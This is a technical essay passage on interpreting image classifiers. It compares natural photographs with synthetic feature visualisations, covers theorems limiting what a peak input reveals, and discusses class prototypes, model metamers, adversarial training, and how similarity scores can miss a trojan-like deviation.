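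Photographs that strongly activate a unit or class can also show what it responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such photographs or synthetic feature visualizations are more helpful. They studied feature maps in Inception-V1. Each feature map records one detector's activations across the whole image.

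In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or images made with Olah's method. In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance (50%).

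A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking, with 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. The figures fell to 73% and about 65% when participants saw only one strongly activating reference image. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing feature maps with especially clear visualisations made little difference, so a poor choice of units doesn't explain the result.

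Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network handles natural inputs. This is reasonable for everyday use, but the trojan competition had a different goal. Someone who looks only at ordinary photographs of lawn mowers will not discover that a spoon has the same effect. Photographs are the natural baseline for predicting ordinary behaviour, and synthetic images are more useful when the relevant photographs are missing.

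The experiment also made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for photographs with more similar activations.

Later studies had similar results. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which synthetic images offered little explanatory advantage over natural ones. In the 2023 comparison of network scale mentioned earlier, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images for every network. In VITAL's own small user study, its images, which match natural activations, led to slightly better predictions than older visualisations did, so making synthetic images more natural may narrow the gap with photographs.

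None of these experiments used Tagade and Rumbelow's prototypes. A study of class prototypes would need a different task, because anyone can predict that a photograph of a goldfish will get a higher "goldfish" logit than one of a library. It would be more useful to show participants a prototype, a set of high-scoring photographs or both, and ask them which of two goldfish photographs the classifier gets wrong. Comparing their accuracy across the three conditions would show what the prototype adds.

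### Retraining and knowledge discovery

Tagade and Rumbelow also propose using prototypes to improve models. A developer would generate prototypes during or after training, notice a problem such as the light-skinned face in the academic gown prototype, add training photographs to correct it, and retrain the model. Tagade and Rumbelow don't carry out this cycle.

A test would have to separate the value of the prototype from the value of extra data. It could compare a ResNet-18 retrained with additional photographs of darker-skinned gown wearers with a copy retrained on the same number of randomly chosen gown photographs. If the first model had a smaller accuracy gap on new photographs, choosing the photographs based on the prototype would have helped. Generating another prototype wouldn't be enough, because the skin colour it shows could change while the accuracy gap remained.

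Their most ambitious proposal is to use prototypes for knowledge discovery. If a model can do something that people can't, its prototypes might show patterns in the data that nobody has noticed. The paper gives no example and leaves this to future work, along with applications to tabular data and language.

Pathology is an obvious place to try this, since models can predict some genetic properties of a tumour from its appearance. Gustav and colleagues suggest applying their method to molecular subtypes, where researchers could check the results against known links between genes and tissue. Their study used classes that pathologists already know and measured success by how well the pathologists agreed. An image of a new pattern might do badly on that measure, because pathologists would have no name for it.

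## What natural activations do not guarantee

An unfamiliar pattern in a prototype would need testing even if the prototype's activations were perfectly natural. A prototype is a single input, but people usually want to know how the classifier treats other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, in general, nobody can work this out from the highest-scoring input.

### Predicting a function from its peak

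The theorems treat a logit or a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the user the inputs where $f$ is lowest and highest, and its values there. The user then tries to predict $f$ for a new input. Guessing the midpoint of those two values is never wrong by more than half the range, and for most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

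A function of one number is enough to show why. Suppose the user knows that $f$ has its lowest value, 0, at input 0 and its highest value, 1, at input 1. Function A rises slowly to 0.01 at input 0.5, then steeply to 1. Function B rises steeply to 0.99 at input 0.5, then slowly to 1. Their visualisations are identical, so the user must make the same prediction for both. Any prediction at input 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

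It doesn't help to know that the function never decreases or that it consists of straight pieces, because both are true of A and B. It doesn't help to know that it is a neural network either, since a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly. Even perfect training doesn't rule out A or B, because for each one there is a possible dataset that it fits best. Geirhos and colleagues go through a series of such assumptions:

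| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its values approximately? | Can they tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even a perfectly trained one | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
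| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that a guarantee is impossible, though some predictions may still be correct. With few exceptions, each function in these rows has the same visualisation as another function whose values elsewhere are very different.

A limit on steepness helps only if it is strict. In the example, a limit of 1 forces the function to be a straight line from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1.5, its value at 0.5 must be between 0.25 and 0.75. With a limit of 2, it can stay at 0 until 0.5 and still reach 1 at the endpoint, so the user learns nothing about the midpoint. Ordinary image classifiers are very steep in places, as adversarial examples show.

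The result for linear functions is more surprising. With two inputs, $f = x_1$ and $f = 1 - x_2$ both reach their lowest value at (0, 1) and their highest at (1, 0). At (1, 1), the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity depends on the limits on pixel values, and Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could remove it. For example, maximising $w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ without such limits gives

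$$x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

so the image displays every weight of the linear function. A penalised image can therefore be more informative than the true maximum. Deep networks aren't linear, however, and the same penalty doesn't reveal how they treat other images.

The theorems concern the worst case, which trained networks may rarely reach. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted activations from synthetic images well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and the theorems, because a viewer's guesses can be right for one function and wrong for its counterpart. They know of no way to tell in advance which of the two a viewer is looking at. Whether ordinary training tends to produce functions for which viewers guess correctly is an open question.

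There is some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of optimisation, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure of linearity, based on the whole optimisation path, had no significant relationship with people's performance.

### The guarantee that a test set gives

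Tagade and Rumbelow reply that every existing evaluation has the same weakness, because two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They therefore present feature visualisation as a useful complement to test-set measurements, though it offers no formal guarantee.

The reply is correct about individual inputs, but a test set does provide a guarantee about averages. Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on $n$ photographs drawn at random from the same source as the photographs it will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat{A}$ is far from the true accuracy $A$:

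$$P\big(|\hat{A} - A| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If 10,000 test photographs are a random sample of the inputs a classifier will receive, its measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability. This holds for any classifier, however complicated. A prototype has no comparable guarantee, because it isn't a random sample of those inputs.

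The guarantee disappears when the classifier is used on photographs from a different source, and it never covers a particular rare failure. Those are the cases Tagade and Rumbelow care about most. A prototype can suggest such a failure, but the statistical support still comes from testing on new photographs. Their reply is a good argument for using both methods, but it doesn't show that the two provide equally strong evidence.

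### A typical input instead of a peak

The theorems are about the input with the highest score, while a prototype should also have typical activations. Geirhos and colleagues write that their results extend to many other ways of choosing the input, including picking the photographs that activate a unit most, as long as the choice doesn't rule out too many functions. Two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently near them.

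Natural activations guarantee little about how a classifier scores other inputs, because they are a property of the chosen input and not of the function. Suppose the photographs of a class correspond to inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 that average 0.5, and an internal unit passes its input on unchanged, so the class-mean activation is also 0.5. One function peaks at 0.9 for an input of 0.5 and stays close to 0.9 for all the photographs. Another has the same peak but falls to 0.1 outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51. Both functions have their prototype at 0.5, where the activation matches the class mean exactly and the score is 0.9.

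The prototype alone doesn't exclude the second function, but a few photographs would distinguish it from the first, since the second function gives most of them a low score. This supports Tagade and Rumbelow's view that prototypes and test sets complement each other.

Closeness does give a guarantee in one place. In the last layer before the logits, let $a(x)$ be the activations for a photograph $x$ and $a(P)$ those for the prototype. The logit is a weighted sum of these activations, so

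$$|S_c(x) - S_c(P)| \le \max_k |w_{ck}| \; \lVert a(x) - a(P) \rVert_1$$

If the largest weight is 0.2 and the two sets of activations are 20 apart in L1 distance, the logits differ by at most 4. But a person who has only the picture can't use this inequality, and anyone who has computed the photograph's activations can compute its logit in one more step without the prototype.

### Matching activations without a recognisable picture

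A prototype has to be readable as well as accurate, and natural activations don't guarantee readability either. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated images whose activations closely matched those of a particular photograph, then asked people what the images showed. They called these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people can't tell apart.

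They started from noise and changed the pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ holds the photograph's activations at one chosen stage of the network and $A'$ those of the generated image. Each run took 24,000 steps. They chose stages through which all the information passes, so a match at one stage carries over to every later stage and to the classification.

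They kept a metamer only if its match was better than any expected between random pairs of training images, as measured by Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and the remaining error. The network also had to put it in the same category as the photograph. The correlations at the matched stage were typically close to 1. The prototypes' average Spearman similarity to their class means was only about 0.55, though a class mean is a different kind of target from one photograph.

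The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "chair". Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 category icons. Random guesses would be correct 6.25% of the time.

For ten networks, people recognised metamers less often as the matched stage got deeper. At the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance, compared with an average of about 89% or higher for natural photographs, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Small differences in how well the activations matched did not explain which metamers people could recognise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech recognition networks with synthetic sounds.

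Different images can produce the same activations because a network discards information. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 activations, but its input has 150,528 pixel values. For small changes, keeping all 512 activations fixed leaves at least 150,016 independent ways to alter the image. Many of these alterations matter to people, although they don't affect the network's output.

Metamers don't show that noise would satisfy Tagade and Rumbelow's definition. The definition covers every layer, whereas a late-stage metamer matches the original photograph's activations from the chosen stage onwards and generally differs in earlier layers. Early-stage metamers closely resembled the original photographs. But a loose match to a class mean leaves far more freedom than a strict match to one photograph in the early layers, which mostly reproduces that photograph.

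An unrecognisable metamer still gives accurate information about the network, because it reveals differences between inputs that don't affect the network's responses. Prototypes are probably readable in large part because of the random transformations and the high-frequency penalty. Feather and colleagues tested a similar smoothness penalty on AlexNet. It made the metamers easier to recognise, though they were still far less recognisable than photographs, and it tended to make the activations match less well. They warn that such additions can hide how much a network's responses differ from human perception.

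### Adversarial training and later metamers

Feather and colleagues also tried networks trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. People recognised these networks' metamers significantly more often, a benefit that training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes adversarial training as the most effective of the changes they tested.

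Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to explain why some networks' metamers are more recognisable than others'. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often than those of the other.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across networks and stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities.

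Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to cancel out the peculiarities of individual networks by matching images to the activations of several networks at once. Their program ran for 40,000 steps, switching to a different network every ten. At about 80% of the networks' depth, metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but those matched to four convolutional networks were recognisable. Metamers matched to four standard vision transformers were not. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that still scored low on recognition.

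Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks and appearance with nine automatic measures, so their results don't establish what people would recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also relied on other networks, and found that they could readily interpret the metamers of an adversarially trained ResNet50, even at deep layers.

Matching images to several networks would be a poor fix for prototypes. Such images favour what the networks have in common, but a developer may need to find the peculiarities of one network.

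Adversarial training doesn't make networks classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested adversarially robust classifiers on images designed to expose their disagreements with people. All four targeted models agreed with people at close to chance level on the images designed to target them. Another 17 models agreed with people more on the same images, but still less than people agreed with each other.

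### One unit among a thousand

Even with a recognisable picture and a high similarity score, one important activation can be completely wrong. Suppose a layer has $n$ units, and the prototype's activations have the same rank order as the class mean's, except that the least active unit has become the most active. That unit moves by $n-1$ ranks, and each of the others moves by one. The Spearman similarity is then

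$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,\big[(n-1)^2 + (n-1)\big]}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

If one of 1,000 units went from least to most active, the similarity would still be about 0.994. In Inception-V1's largest layer, which has 802,816 activations, it would be 0.99999. Even if one of that layer's 64 detectors went from least to most active at all of its positions, the similarity would be about 0.91. Tagade and Rumbelow's scores vary by about 0.06, so the 0.006 change from one unit in 1,000 would be too small to notice.

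L1 distance is more sensitive to a large activation, but one can still go undetected. In the earlier example of 512 independent units with a standard deviation of 1, almost every photograph is between 370 and 450 from the class mean. If one unit is 10 above its mean and the others vary naturally, the distance rises by only about 9, well within the normal variation. If that unit has a weight of 0.5 in the class logit, the logit rises by 5. With the other logits unchanged, the odds of this class against any other increase by a factor of about 148.

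A trojan trigger that works through a few units could therefore pass both tests, so a good average score doesn't show that the image gets its logit in the usual way. Reporting the largest deviation in each layer, with each unit measured relative to its own normal variation, would catch the example above. In 512 independent Gaussian units, the largest deviation is usually a little over 3 standard deviations, so a deviation of 10 would stand out. Weighting each deviation by its effect on the logit would also show which deviations matter to the classifier's output.

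These problems can arise in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that their visualisations misled viewers while accuracy hardly changed. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they don't address this problem.
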